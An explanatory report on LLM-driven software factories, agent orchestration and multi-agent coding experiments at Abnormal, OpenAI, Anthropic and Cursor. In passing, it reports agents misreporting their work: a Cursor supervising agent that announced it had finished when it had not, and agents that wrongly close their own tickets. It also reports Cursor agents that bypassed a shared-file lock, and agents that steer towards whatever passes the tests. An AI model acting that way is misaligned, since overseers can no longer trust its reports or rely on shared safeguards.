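# Self-improving software factories and agent operating systems built on language models: what has been demonstrated and what remains open

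## What software factories and agent operating systems are meant to do

A software factory, in the sense that became common in 2026, is a repeatable process in which many AI agents turn requests into tested, merged and released changes to software, while people set the goals and design the process. An agent operating system is software that schedules many agents and manages the memory, tools and permissions they share. Both are built on large language models, which are programs that generate continuations of text, including computer code. Companies that build or sell these systems often call them self-improving, which can mean several quite different things.

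### One bug fix, from report to release

A small repair can introduce most of the vocabulary, and repairs are representative of the work. Yoon reports in *Can software factories actually work?* that fixes are the largest type of commit (a saved change to the code) at the analytics company PostHog, at 40%, and that 63% of changed lines are in files that already existed.

Suppose a customer complains that a spreadsheet exported from a sales report is missing its last row, and the complaint enters a queue as a ticket. A language model alone can do little with the ticket, because it only generates text and its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time, is too small for a large codebase. So a surrounding program supplies a sandbox (an isolated workspace holding a copy of the code), commands for searching files and running tests, and written instructions. The model generates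 a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the context window, and the model generates the next command. An agent is a language model that runs in this kind of loop, choosing actions and reading the results until it stops. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: instructions, tools, sandbox, memory, tests and stopping rules.

Designers can choose how much freedom the agent has inside the loop. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) describes two ways to handle a bug. In a pure loop, the agent decides everything as it goes, including whether to run the tests and when the job is finished. The alternative is a fixed graph of steps, where the agent still has to work out how to do each step but cannot skip any. It reproduces the bug or asks for more information, finds the cause, tries a fix, and runs the tests. If the tests fail, it goes back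 to the fix step. Once they pass, the fix goes to review, and the job ends only when the fix is approved.

Say the agent finds that the export code stops counting one row early. It corrects the line, adds a test and opens a pull request, which proposes adding the change to the codebase. Continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests every proposed change, starts automatically. The checks and approvals a change must pass before it is merged are together called the merge gate. AI Engineer's *Software Factories* notes that the cloud agent made by GitHub, the code-hosting service, can work on a separate branch of the code but cannot approve or merge a pull request. Osmani recommends a similar limit, where the agent should open a draft, list the checks it ran, the remaining risks and any decision a person still has to make, then stop.

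A merged change still has to be released. AI Engineer, which runs a conference series for people who build with these models, separates four claims that are easily confused: that a proposed change exists, that it meets the agreed requirements, that it has reached its users, and that it has helped them. In the missing-row example, passing tests are evidence that the change meets the requirements. They do not establish that the corrected export is running on the customer's system, or that the last row was what the customer cared about. After release, monitoring picks up errors and complaints and turns them into new tickets, which start the cycle again. In Osmani's account, nearly every step in that cycle now costs close to nothing, except the review gate, where somebody has to judge whether the change is right.

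### An old name for a new process

The term "software factory" is much older than language models. In a 1968 paper, Bob Bemer, an engineer at General Electric, urged the company to build one to reduce the differences in productivity between programmers. Cusumano (1992), in *The Software Factory*, quotes his definition of it as a programming environment "residing upon and controlled by a computer". People would write, check and use programs there with standard tools, and the environment would keep cost records so that managers could estimate the next job. Bemer's list of tools included simulators, accumulated test cases and programs for verifying interfaces. Much of this list could describe a harness today. General Electric's commitment to the idea ended when it left the computer business in 1970.

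Hitachi opened the first facility called a software factory in 1969, when skilled programmers were scarce in Japan and customers were complaining about defects. Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu followed in the 1970s. People wrote the software in these factories (Hitachi's two sites housed about 11,000 in 1991), and the companies standardized methods, tools and the reuse of existing code. At Hitachi, the share of projects that reached quality assurance late fell from over 72% in 1970 to an average of about 12% between 1975 and 1985. At Toshiba, monthly output per person rose from 1,390 lines in 1976 to over 3,100 in 1985, counted in equivalent assembler lines, and major faults found after final testing fell from between 7 and 20 per thousand lines to between 0.05 and 0.2. Toshiba attributed most of this to reuse, which had reached 48% of delivered code. Cusumano's survey *The software factory* (1989)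 found that Japanese and American facilities were more similar than different.

According to Cusumano, the software factory method worked best when each project resembled the last. System Development Corporation, an American contractor, opened a factory of about 200 programmers in Santa Monica in 1975–1976 and put roughly ten projects through it. Its managers claimed that all but one were finished on time and within budget. The exception was a system for the Los Angeles police, an unfamiliar application whose specification took at least a year longer than planned, leaving factory programmers idle. Program managers did not have to use the factory and preferred to build their own software, and the factory fell into disuse after 1978. Fujitsu had similar but milder trouble because many of its projects depended on close contact with customers.

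Microsoft's version started from that limit. Jack Greenfield and Keith Short published a paper in 2003 and a book in 2004 on what Microsoft's *Why the name "software factories"?* (2004) calls the industrialization of software production. They planned to study a family of similar applications, separate the common features from those that varied, and prepare specialized languages, frameworks and templates that developers could use to assemble each new application in the family. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (一色, 2026), who ran a series of articles on the idea in 2005, recalls that requests that didn't fit the prepared pattern had to be handled with other methods, such as agile development, and that the initial investment looked too heavy for wide adoption.

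Software factories no longer need a fixed product template, because a language model can write code for a request that nobody anticipated. Isshiki interprets this as a shift in focus from the structure of the product to the process that makes and checks each change. This removes only one of the old obstacles, since somebody must still specify what the software has to do and judge whether the result is acceptable. The Los Angeles police project lost a year or more at the specification step.

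### How much people hand over

Dan Shapiro, chief executive of Glowforge, created the most widely used scale for this. In an opening passage quoted in *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026), he wrote that he had watched dozens of companies pass through the same tiers, and that they reminded him of the levels of driving automation that the American road-safety regulator set out in 2013. The scale has six levels, numbered zero to five. The table follows Willison's summary, with details from a Scrum.org article, *Embracing AI-assisted software product development as an individual, a team, an organization* (2026).

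| Level | Shapiro's name | What the model does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Suggests the next few characters or lines | Writes the code |
| 1 | Coding intern | Writes boilerplate and small, separate pieces | Writes the important parts and reviews the rest in full |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works as a programming partner across several files | Reviews every line |
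| 3 | Developer | Writes most of the code, often on parallel tasks | Reviews code full time |
| 4 | Engineering team | Builds and tests from a specification for hours | Works on specifications and plans, then checks the results |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Turns specifications into finished software | Designs the system and reads no code |

The top level is called the dark factory, after manufacturing plants staffed only by robots, which can run with the lights off. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has run such plants since 2001. In a software dark factory, no person writes or reads the code. Shapiro said he knew a handful of teams working this way, each with fewer than five people. Willison, a programmer who has followed the field closely, had seen a demonstration by one such team and found it convincing. He later identified the team as the group at the company StrongDM.

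The scale's levels record what people have stopped doing, not quality. A team could reach level 5 tomorrow by no longer reading its code, and Osmani remarks that going dark is surprisingly easy at first because review is the step that slows everything down. Nobody seems to have measured how teams are distributed across the levels. *Embracing AI-assisted software product development* guessed in February 2026 that most were at level 2 or below and clearly fewer than 1% at level 5, and added that no study had used the scale.

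A stricter test comes from an engineer at an enterprise software company who has helped build such a system. Shrivu, in *Designing Software for Software Factories*, sets four conditions:

- The factory must work on customers' feature requests and bug reports in their raw form. If a product manager has to scope each ticket, or an engineer has to cut it into pieces, it does not count.
- People may review at certain stages and may stop a run, but no stage may depend on a person working alongside the agent.
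- Every review must change the system itself, so that the need for review shrinks over time.
- Many requests must be able to go through at once, with throughput limited by spending and not by a shared test environment or something else that a person controls.

He would measure the result by the time from request to deployment, the number of review comments, and the share of requests that fall back to ordinary development.

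These conditions permit human reviewers, so a factory can meet them without being dark. On a strict reading, though, reviewers cannot remain a bottleneck, which is possible only if the factory really does learn from their reviews. Many systems called software factories would fail before reaching that requirement. In an O'Reilly article (2026), a developer divides his own factory, Squid, into eight stages: triage, brainstorming, planning, implementation, review, automated tests, release and monitoring. He expects that people will always do the brainstorming and planning. This disagreement hardly matters for the missing spreadsheet row, because the ticket almost specifies the fix, but it matters a great deal for a complaint that the sales report is confusing.

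Proponents of software factories and of agent operating systems describe the same change in developers' work. Osmani (2026), in *The Factory Model*, tells developers that they are now building the factory that builds their software. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, puts people "on the loop", where they build and manage the process instead of inspecting every line or leaving the agents to work unsupervised.

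### The operating-system analogy

When a factory runs fifty agents, they compete for the same models, test machines and files, and some of them should not have access to the customer database. Ordinary operating systems have long handled this problem for programs that share one machine. They give each running program (a process) turns on the processor, allot memory, move data that is not in use out to disk, and control access to devices.

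*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) compares the language model to the kernel, the core of an operating system, and agents to the applications that run on it. The context window corresponds to main memory, which is fast but limited. External storage corresponds to files, and retrieving a relevant document into the context window resembles loading data from disk. Physical tools correspond to devices such as printers, software tools to programming libraries, and the user's prompts to commands. According to Bytepawn's *Karpathy* summary, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar comparison in a 2025 talk, likening a frontier model to a 1960s mainframe that many users share and pay for by use. He compared the context window to the mainframe's memory and tool calls to system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel.

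The comparison with memory is the most useful part. A model has a hard limit on its input, and Ge and colleagues add that irrelevant text can distract it even below that limit, so the system has to select what to include. The comparison with a kernel is weaker. A conventional kernel enforces permissions in code, regardless of what a program requests, but if the model itself is the kernel, what is allowed depends on how the model interprets text.

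Later research designs tend to move that job elsewhere. The survey *Large Model Based Agents* (2024) describes an agent kernel that sits beside the ordinary kernel and consists of a scheduler and separate managers for context, short-term memory, long-term storage, tools and access. AIOS, the best-known research system of this type, took its name from the vision of Ge and colleagues. *Quine* (2026) drops the operating-system analogy and runs each agent as an actual process under the standard Unix-style interface. It argues that agent frameworks keep rebuilding scheduling and message passing that operating systems have provided for decades.

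Practitioners use "agent operating system" more loosely, for whatever assigns work to coding agents, gives them workspaces and keeps them running. They want such a system because an individual agent, according to an article in LeadDev, starts each job with no memory of its last run. The article uses "software factory" for the coordinating system its author wants, and the two terms do overlap. OpenAI's Symphony offers one possible way to separate them. According to Isshiki, who does not call it an operating system, its specification covers watching for tickets, preparing workspaces and managing agent runs, and leaves pull requests and responses to review to a separately defined workflow. On this division, the operating system allocates resources and the factory takes a request through to release.

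### What "self-improving" can mean

After the fix for the missing row, the product, the harness or the underlying model could improve. The product improves if monitoring detects that another export drops its header and files a ticket that an agent resolves. The harness improves if a reviewer comments that every change to an export needs a test on the first and last rows, and the comment goes into the agents' standing instructions, so that later changes include the test. Neither of these improves the underlying model. That would happen if a model developer trained on the record of many such repairs and produced a model that makes fewer counting errors in any harness.

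Product improvement is the most modest claim and the one that sales language most often relies on. Factory.ai, a company that sells these systems, advertises "a self-improving system for your Software Development Life Cycle". In the eight stages that O'Reilly published, the "self-improving" part is monitoring that turns alerts, errors and incidents into new tickets. PostHog promises "self-driving products", which Yoon explains as giving agents the logs and traces that human engineers would use to find a fault. All this may be valuable, but maintenance teams do the same work, and a factory that works this way might not get better at repairs with experience.

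Improvements to the harness are meant to make the factory better at its job. The clearest version of this goal is Shrivu's condition that the review gate should make itself unnecessary. The gains could in principle build on one another if agents with a better harness were also better at improving it, but they could equally run out once the instructions cover the common mistakes. Shrivu presents the condition as a requirement for a proper factory and a lesson from his company's work, not as a measured result.

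The largest promise is improvement of the model itself. *Embracing AI-assisted software product development* says that AI systems are now capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning that they help build more capable successors, and cites remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the World Economic Forum. This is a second-hand report without measurements, and it concerns companies that train models. Most factories run on a model that somebody else trained, and repairing a sales report doesn't change that model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). However, Osmani, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, observes that developers train the models behind such agents by reinforcement (rewarding successful attempts) inside the agents' own harnesses. He thinks this makes the models fluent with their tools but does much less for the long-term upkeep of code,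 because tests return results in seconds while the problems caused by a bad architecture may take years to appear.

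## Turning a goal into work that an agent can finish

The ticket about the missing spreadsheet row nearly specified the fix. Many tickets don't, and some need no code at all. Before an agent writes anything, a factory has to turn the request into a task with a recognizable end, then keep the agent on that task until somebody accepts the result or takes the work back. Isshiki (一色) points out that factories produce changes, such as a repair or a new feature, and that even a new application is built as a series of changes. Each change goes through roughly the same steps: intake, a plan, an isolated copy of the code, implementation, self-checks, review by other agents, and finally a merge or a return to a person.

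### One ticket in the Nora factory

The security company Abnormal runs a factory called Nora, whose first pilot went badly. Nora spent a week on one team's 16 tickets and opened 19 pull requests for 13 of them. None fixed its ticket on the first try, and at least six of the 16 tickets needed no code change. Abnormal blames one underlying problem on the agent, which had no map of the code. The others were organizational: product decisions were not written down, reviews had no deadline, and some services could not deploy on their own.

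Nora now starts every ticket with research. Agents read the ticket, related tickets, transcripts of customer calls and internal documentation, and search a copy of the code. They must first determine whether the ticket requires a code change. The table follows one ticket from September 2026, about a customer's security dashboard that repeatedly showed no results in searches.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
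| 08:48 | A support engineer files the bug |
| 09:02 | Nora posts its research: the ticket needs a code change, there are three possible fixes, and the smallest is best |
| 12:29 | Nora attaches a plan and opens a draft pull request |
| 12:38 | The on-call engineer marks the change ready for review; a coding agent has edited two files and added seven passing tests in under eight minutes |
| 12:40 | The on-call engineer approves it |
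| 13:34 | A second engineer approves it, and it merges a minute later |
| 16:06 | After the regular deployment, the on-call engineer closes the ticket |

Research and coding together took about 22 minutes of the seven hours and 18 minutes, so a faster coding agent would have made almost no difference to the total. Nearly three and a half hours passed between the research and the plan, for reasons that Abnormal does not give, and another two and a half hours passed between the merge and the closing of the ticket.

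The plan set the task's limits. It specified the two files, the test command and the team to review the change, and it listed what the change would not touch. A person approves each plan before any code exists, and Nora's instructions allow one pull request per plan. Merged factory pull requests have a median of 94 changed lines, compared with 129 for ordinary human ones and 263 for those that engineers produced by directing an agent themselves. The comparison probably makes the factory's changes look slightly smaller than they are, because its median excludes unmerged ones and small changes are easier to accept.

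The coding agent works in a sandbox that holds no credentials for Abnormal's cloud account. It can reach a list of approved services, but within the company's own infrastructure it can reach only a test environment. It is told to run the relevant tests before each commit and to list anything it could not verify. A further review step checks the change against the company's architecture, security and legal documents. Any stage can hand the ticket back to a person, and Abnormal treats each return as a sign that the documents, tools or architecture need fixing.

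By October, Nora had researched more than 18,000 tickets and merged more than 360 pull requests. The 2% ratio between these figures doesn't measure Nora's success rate, because Nora researches tickets widely but only some teams have opted in to automated pull requests. Many tickets also need no code. One team found that 80–90% of its tickets only needed an explanation to the customer, so it uses only Nora's research.

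A better denominator would be the tickets for which Nora opened a pull request. Abnormal mentions that 20 of about 1,168 tickets got a second pull request, which suggests that about 1,168 got a first and that roughly three in ten of those led to a merge. This estimate is rough because the ticket and merge counts may cover different periods.

Merge rates also depend heavily on whether a person looks at the pull request. Most pull requests requested by an automatic rule never got a human review, and nearly all of those that closed unmerged had never been looked at by a person. From June to September, pull requests that a person had asked for merged 55% of the time if they had a named owner and 28% if they did not, though engineers may put their names on the more promising ones. The kind of work matters too. The four strongest projects, all run by internal engineering teams, merged 61–82% of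 their pull requests. The project for customer issues merged 18.6%, because a product manager first had to refine the requirements of most tickets. These figures don't account for escapes, which are merged fixes that later turn out to be wrong or incomplete.

### A codebase built for agents

Abnormal fitted agents to existing code, but a team at OpenAI started with an empty repository. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product on which nobody was allowed to write code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced the first files in late August 2025 using a few existing templates. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. That is an average of nearly 700 lines per pull request, far more than a typical Nora repair, though building from nothing takes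 larger changes. Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

An engineer described a task, and Codex made the change and reviewed it. Codex then asked other agents for reviews and revised the change until they all approved it. Engineers could also review the change but did not have to, and agents often merged their own pull requests. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours. Few checks could block a merge, and the team often handled unreliable tests by rerunning them. Lopopolo argues that this is reasonable when agents produce far more than people can read, because mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work, but concedes that it would be irresponsible at low volume. The approach also seems easier to defend for an internal beta than for a security product with paying customers.

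Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and structure. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what was missing from its environment and had Codex add it. Most of what they added falls into three groups.

**Documents.** Agents keep no memory between jobs, so everything they need to know, including decisions made in chat threads, has to be somewhere they can read it. The team first tried one large instruction file. It took up context window space that the task and code needed, gave every rule the same weight, went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with AGENTS.md, a table of contents of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design decisions, product specifications, known technical debt and plans. An agent opens only what its task requires. Plans for complex work include logs of progress and decisions, so a later agent can continue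 from them. CI checks that the documents are current and correctly linked, and a recurring agent looks for passages that no longer match the code.

**Enforced layers.** Agents can ignore documents, so the team also used programs to enforce its main architectural rules. Each business area in the codebase has the same sequence of layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies may run in only one direction. Shared services such as login enter through a single interface. Linters, programs that scan code for rule violations, reject anything else. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages put repair instructions into the agent's context window, so no one has to write a new instruction for each violation.

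For each change, Codex can start a separate copy of the application with its own logs and performance measurements, which disappear when the task ends. It can also operate the application through a browser and take screenshots. Because the agent can measure the result and try again, it can finish a task such as making the service start in under 800 milliseconds. From a single prompt, Codex can now reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix it, record a second video and merge the change. Lopopolo warns against assuming that this would work elsewhere without a similar investment.

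The agents also copied patterns already in the repository, including bad ones. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. This could not keep up with the agents' output, so the engineers wrote mechanical rules, such as using shared utilities instead of private duplicates. Background agents now regularly scan for violations, update a quality grade for each part of the product, and propose small repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute, and they merge automatically. Freeing those Fridays is a gain if the code stayed as clean as before, but the account includes no measurements of that, and Lopopolo says nobody knows how the architecture of such a codebase will hold up over several years.

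The team estimates that the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand, which is the best-known figure from the experiment. No second team built the same product by hand for comparison, and Lopopolo does not explain how the team arrived at the estimate. Böckeler, a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that OpenAI has a vested interest in the belief that AI can maintain code. She also objects that the report's measures all concern the code's internal quality and that verification of what the product does is missing. That is slightly too strong, since Codex operates the application to check its fixes, but readers cannot tell from the report how often those checks missed a fault.

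Böckeler also doubts that adding such a harness to an old codebase is always worth the effort, because many old codebases are too irregular. Nora suggests that a narrower version can work with much less rebuilding. Teams at Abnormal have written 88 short context files, most of them a few lines that link to a guide the team already had. Edits to these files reach the next run within 15 minutes. According to Isshiki (一色), the Japanese company freee likewise says its factory is effective where specifications and business rules are already written down.

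These documents are the main way either factory could improve with experience. Abnormal, at least, can test changes to them. An engineer can replay an old ticket with an edited context file, hiding Nora's earlier comments so that the agent cannot copy the previous answer. For instructions that all its coding agents share, the company runs 15 merged pull requests through the old and new versions and has a judge compare the results without knowing which version produced them. It has not published results from either test. Weekly jobs also search tickets, reviews and chat threads for lessons and propose edits, but few of those edits are merged.

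### Keeping the agents supplied

Once the OpenAI repository worked, the engineers' attention became the limit. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, report that most people could comfortably manage three to five agent sessions before forgetting which session was doing what. They built Symphony, an orchestrator (a program that assigns work to agents) that takes tasks from the team's ticket tracker. For a large job, an engineer can request a plan first. After the engineer accepts it, an agent divides it into tickets and records which depend on others. In one case, agents upgraded a user-interface library only after other agents had replaced the build tool it relied on.

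Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, the Spanish edition of the post, print the scheduling rules at length. With the default settings, they work as follows:

1. Every 30 seconds, Symphony reads the tracker and picks open tickets that no agent has claimed, by priority and then by age. It skips new tickets that are waiting for another one, and it runs at most ten agents at once.
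2. Each ticket gets its own workspace, which remains in place between runs.
3. The agent receives the full task on its first turn. If the ticket is still open when the turn ends, Symphony starts another turn in the same conversation with a short instruction to continue, up to a limit of 20.
4. If the agent shows no activity for five minutes, Symphony stops it and schedules a new attempt. The delay after a failure starts at ten seconds and doubles each time, up to five minutes.
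5. If somebody closes the ticket in the meantime, Symphony stops the agent and deletes the workspace.

An agent can work for hours under these rules, but none of them requires a check of the code. Symphony continues while the ticket is open, and the agent normally updates the ticket, so an agent that wrongly marks its work as finished will end its own run. Each team defines what counts as finished in a separate file, WORKFLOW.md, which it keeps with its code. The file can require tests or a video of the new feature, and it can end the agent's part at a stage called "Human Review". Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that their own file records steps that people had always followed but never written down.

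In the team's early versions, the agent was one fixed step that only implemented a ticket. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found this too limiting and now give agents an objective and tools, including ones for reading test logs and responding to reviews. This goes against Osmani's fixed graph of steps and Nora's approved plans. The disagreement may stem from how much harm a wrong result does. OpenAI's engineers throw away explorations they don't like and say they lose almost nothing when one fails, whereas at Abnormal every unnecessary pull request takes a reviewer's time. OpenAI's engineers did lose the ability to correct an agent midway, and some results missed the point completely. They still work directly with an agent on ambiguous problems.

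Some teams at OpenAI merged six times as many pull requests within three weeks of adopting Symphony. The post does not report how many teams saw no increase. The number of merged pull requests could also have grown faster than the amount of useful work, because one ticket can produce several pull requests and speculative changes had become much easier to try.

### Testing the loop against a plain harness

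None of these companies compared its harness with a simpler one on the same tasks. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, did. Their system leaves an existing coding harness unchanged and runs it repeatedly in three roles. A planner reads the specification and the last test report and chooses at most three priorities, along with the working behaviour that the next change must preserve. A developer then changes the software and tests it along the way. Finally, a tester examines the result and writes the next report. If S is the specification, A the software, D the plan and E the test report, loop t consists of:

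Dₜ = Plan(S, Eₜ₋₁), Aₜ = Develop(Aₜ₋₁; S, Dₜ), Eₜ = Test(Aₜ; S, Dₜ)

The developer's own tests are used only to decide whether the software is ready to hand over. The tester works on a frozen copy, so it cannot repair the software it is judging. It may mark a requirement as verified only if a log, screenshot or recorded session supports this, not just because the right code is present. However, all three roles use the same model, and the tester derives its checks from the specification that the developer has also read. These checks are therefore weaker than a held-out scenario, which the developer never sees.

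Yan and colleagues tried three combinations of harness and model on three benchmarks: 45 tasks that require building a playable game, 15 difficult engineering and research tasks from FrontierSWE, and ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. The table gives the average scores for one pass of the plain harness and for three loops.

| Harness and model | Games (0–100) | FrontierSWE (mean reward) | ProgramBench (% of tests passed) |
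|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 0.31 → 0.54 | 60.4 → 66.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 45.3 → 57.6 |
| Pi, MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 0.26 → 0.55 | 35.8 → 52.7 |

This comparison favours the loops, which get three development passes while the plain harness gets one. For the games, Yan and colleagues therefore also gave Codex two more passes, with a simple instruction to continue developing and testing. That raised its score from 49.6 to 58.2, so about 40% of the 22-point gain came from the extra passes alone. The rest does not seem to come from using more tokens (the units of text a model processes). Two loops scored 64.8 with 5.7 million tokens per task, while three plain passes used 6.3 million and scored lower.

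The test reports explain only part of the advantage. A single loop scored 59.7, ten points more than a single plain pass, before any report could have influenced the work. Those ten points must come from the plan and the more detailed instructions. When the experimenters withheld the reports from the planner, the score after three loops fell by 6.3 points. Rebuilding the software from nothing in each loop lowered the score by 7.9 points and used about a third more tokens. Each of these scores is an average over 45 games, with only one run per game, so small differences mean little. Repeating the loop did not help with four of the 15 FrontierSWE tasks, which earned a reward of zero with every model after every loop.

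For a longer trial, Yan and colleagues gave the system a requirements document for *Fusepoint*, a first-person shooter with a five-minute bomb-defusal mission and 18 enemies. The run lasted several days and more than 70 loops, and people intervened only to restore network or model access. By loop 70 the agents had recorded 81 issues and closed 65. They had reopened 17 because a later change broke behaviour that had already passed its tests. The number of open issues grew during the first 27 loops and began to fall only after loop 49, when most planned features were in place. The result is a playable game with a story, combat, menus and sound. There is no version built with a plain harness to compare it with, and the model that wrote the code also decided when to close an issue.

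## Running many agents on one codebase

In Symphony, each agent has its own ticket and workspace. Some projects instead put many agents on a single piece of software, so the agents change the same files. They need a way to divide the work and avoid overwriting one another's changes. There are three common arrangements: agents choose tasks and lock them, planners assign tasks to workers, or agents react to what others post on a shared board.

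### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents at Anthropic took two weeks to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access, and their nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000. The compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust code. It can build a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor, as well as programs such as SQLite and Redis, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. These are Carlini's own measurements.

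The agents divided the work with lock files:

1. Each agent starts in a fresh container with its own copy of the code and reads the notes that earlier sessions left in the repository.
2. It chooses a task and claims it by adding a small text file to a shared folder, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`.
3. If two agents claim the same task, git, the program that combines everyone's changes, rejects the second claim and that agent has to choose again.
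4. The agent does the work, merges the other agents' changes into its copy, uploads the result and deletes the lock file.
5. A loop starts a new session and the agent chooses another task.

The agents had no orchestrator and no channel for messages. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because unsupervised agents work towards whatever passes the tests. Agents would run tests for hours if he let them, so he added a fast option that ran a 1% or 10% sample. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

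Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent could take a different small open-source program and try to compile it. But compiling the Linux kernel is one large task, so locks couldn't keep the agents on separate work. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

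Carlini solved this by using GCC, a mature free compiler, as a reference program, meaning one trusted to be right and used to check new code's behaviour. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the test recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow down the fault. Suppose 20 of the kernel's files trigger a bug. An agent that compiles a random 5% of the files with the new compiler will hit one of these on average, probably a different one from the other agents. With this test, the agents could work in parallel again, although some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding these took a further search. A person noticed that the agents were stuck and found a way to split the task.

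The compiler still depends on GCC in places. PCs with x86 processors start Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for this stage to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this stage instead. The agents also began an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but both were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's versions in his demonstration. Even with all its optimizations on, the new compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of its optimizations off.

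New features and fixes often broke things that already worked, which is more worrying for a factory. Carlini added CI and stricter checks near the end of the project but still could not remove several of the limitations. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, the newest Opus in February 2026. He doesn't report a run with a single agent, so it is unclear how much time the other 15 saved.

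### The part that agents cannot split

The trouble with the kernel is an extreme case of a limit known as Amdahl's law. If only one agent at a time can do a share *s* of the work, and *n* agents divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*)

If *s* were 20%, an illustrative figure not measured on any project, sixteen agents would need 0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25 of the time that one agent needs, so they would be at most four times as fast. Thirty-two agents would be 4.4 times as fast, and no number of agents could be more than five times as fast. Halving the share that cannot be split would help more than doubling the agents, because with *s* at 10% the original sixteen would be 6.4 times as fast. Carlini's GCC test reduced the share that could not be split.

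The law is optimistic because it leaves out coordination. Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on software projects, that adding developers also adds communication between them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that build applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and beyond that both per-agent and total use rose. Token use doesn't show that eight agents produce the best software or finish first.

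### Planners, workers and a web browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, also began with locks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents of equal status that used a shared file to check what the others were doing, claim tasks and update their own status. A lock was meant to stop two agents from taking the same task, but agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got as much done as two or three. Under Amdahl's law, that result matches a workload in which 30–47% of the work cannot be split.

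Cursor then removed the locks and made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust. However, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for the whole project.

Anthropic's agents also chose their own tasks, but locks worked for them. Two differences could each explain this. Carlini's setup used a separate lock file for each task, whereas Cursor's agents all had to update the same file. The compiler also came with test suites in which every failing test was a ready-made task. Neither company tested these differences separately.

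Cursor's next design divided the agents into roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and at the end of each cycle a judge decided whether to continue. According to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a follow-up post, this worked better but had to wait for the slowest worker. The team tried giving one agent the planning and the supervision, and removed the judge. That agent had too many jobs. It stopped at random, wrote code itself when it should have been delegating, and announced that it had finished when it had not. The design that Cursor kept works as follows:

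1. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal. It creates tasks and writes no code.
2. If part of the goal is large enough, the planner starts a subplanner that takes over that part and can divide it further.
3. A worker takes one task and completes it on its own copy of the code, without contact with other workers.
4. The worker then sends its planner a note with what it did, what it found and any concerns, and the planner uses this to create more tasks.

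Some separate evidence supports giving each worker its own copy. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared this with a shared workspace in which a manager told agents to stay out of one another's files. On Commit0-Lite, where agents rebuild Python libraries from a skeleton, a single agent scored 53.1%, a team in a shared workspace 56.1%, and a team with separate copies 59.1%. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers and have no file structure to follow, a single agent scored 57.2%, a team in a shared workspace 55.5%, and a team with separate copies 63.3%.

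A hierarchy typically fails when all the work has to pass through one agent. Cursor had added an integrator to check and merge everything, but hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it, so Lin removed it. Vague instructions at the top also affect every worker. When the instructions said to implement web specifications, agents spent time on features that hardly anyone uses, and the first version's architecture could not be extended into a complete browser.

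In January, Lin reported that the system's agents had spent close to a week building a browser "from scratch" and had written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. (Fortune (2026) wrote of "millions of lines".) In the follow-up, he adds that the system reached about 1,000 commits per hour and needed no intervention after it started. He mentions trillions of tokens, compared with about 2.1 billion for Anthropic's compiler. He doesn't report in either post how many web standards tests the browser passes, which would be more informative than the number of lines.

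Outside readers soon found that the project's CI was failing and that the repository had no instructions for building the browser. Cursor added instructions within days. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser window, which he described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign. On his own site, a closing quotation mark appeared several times. He was impressed, and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents had not just wrapped an existing engine. In a later interview with Willison, Lin said the agents themselves had chosen to switch off one engine they were still writing.

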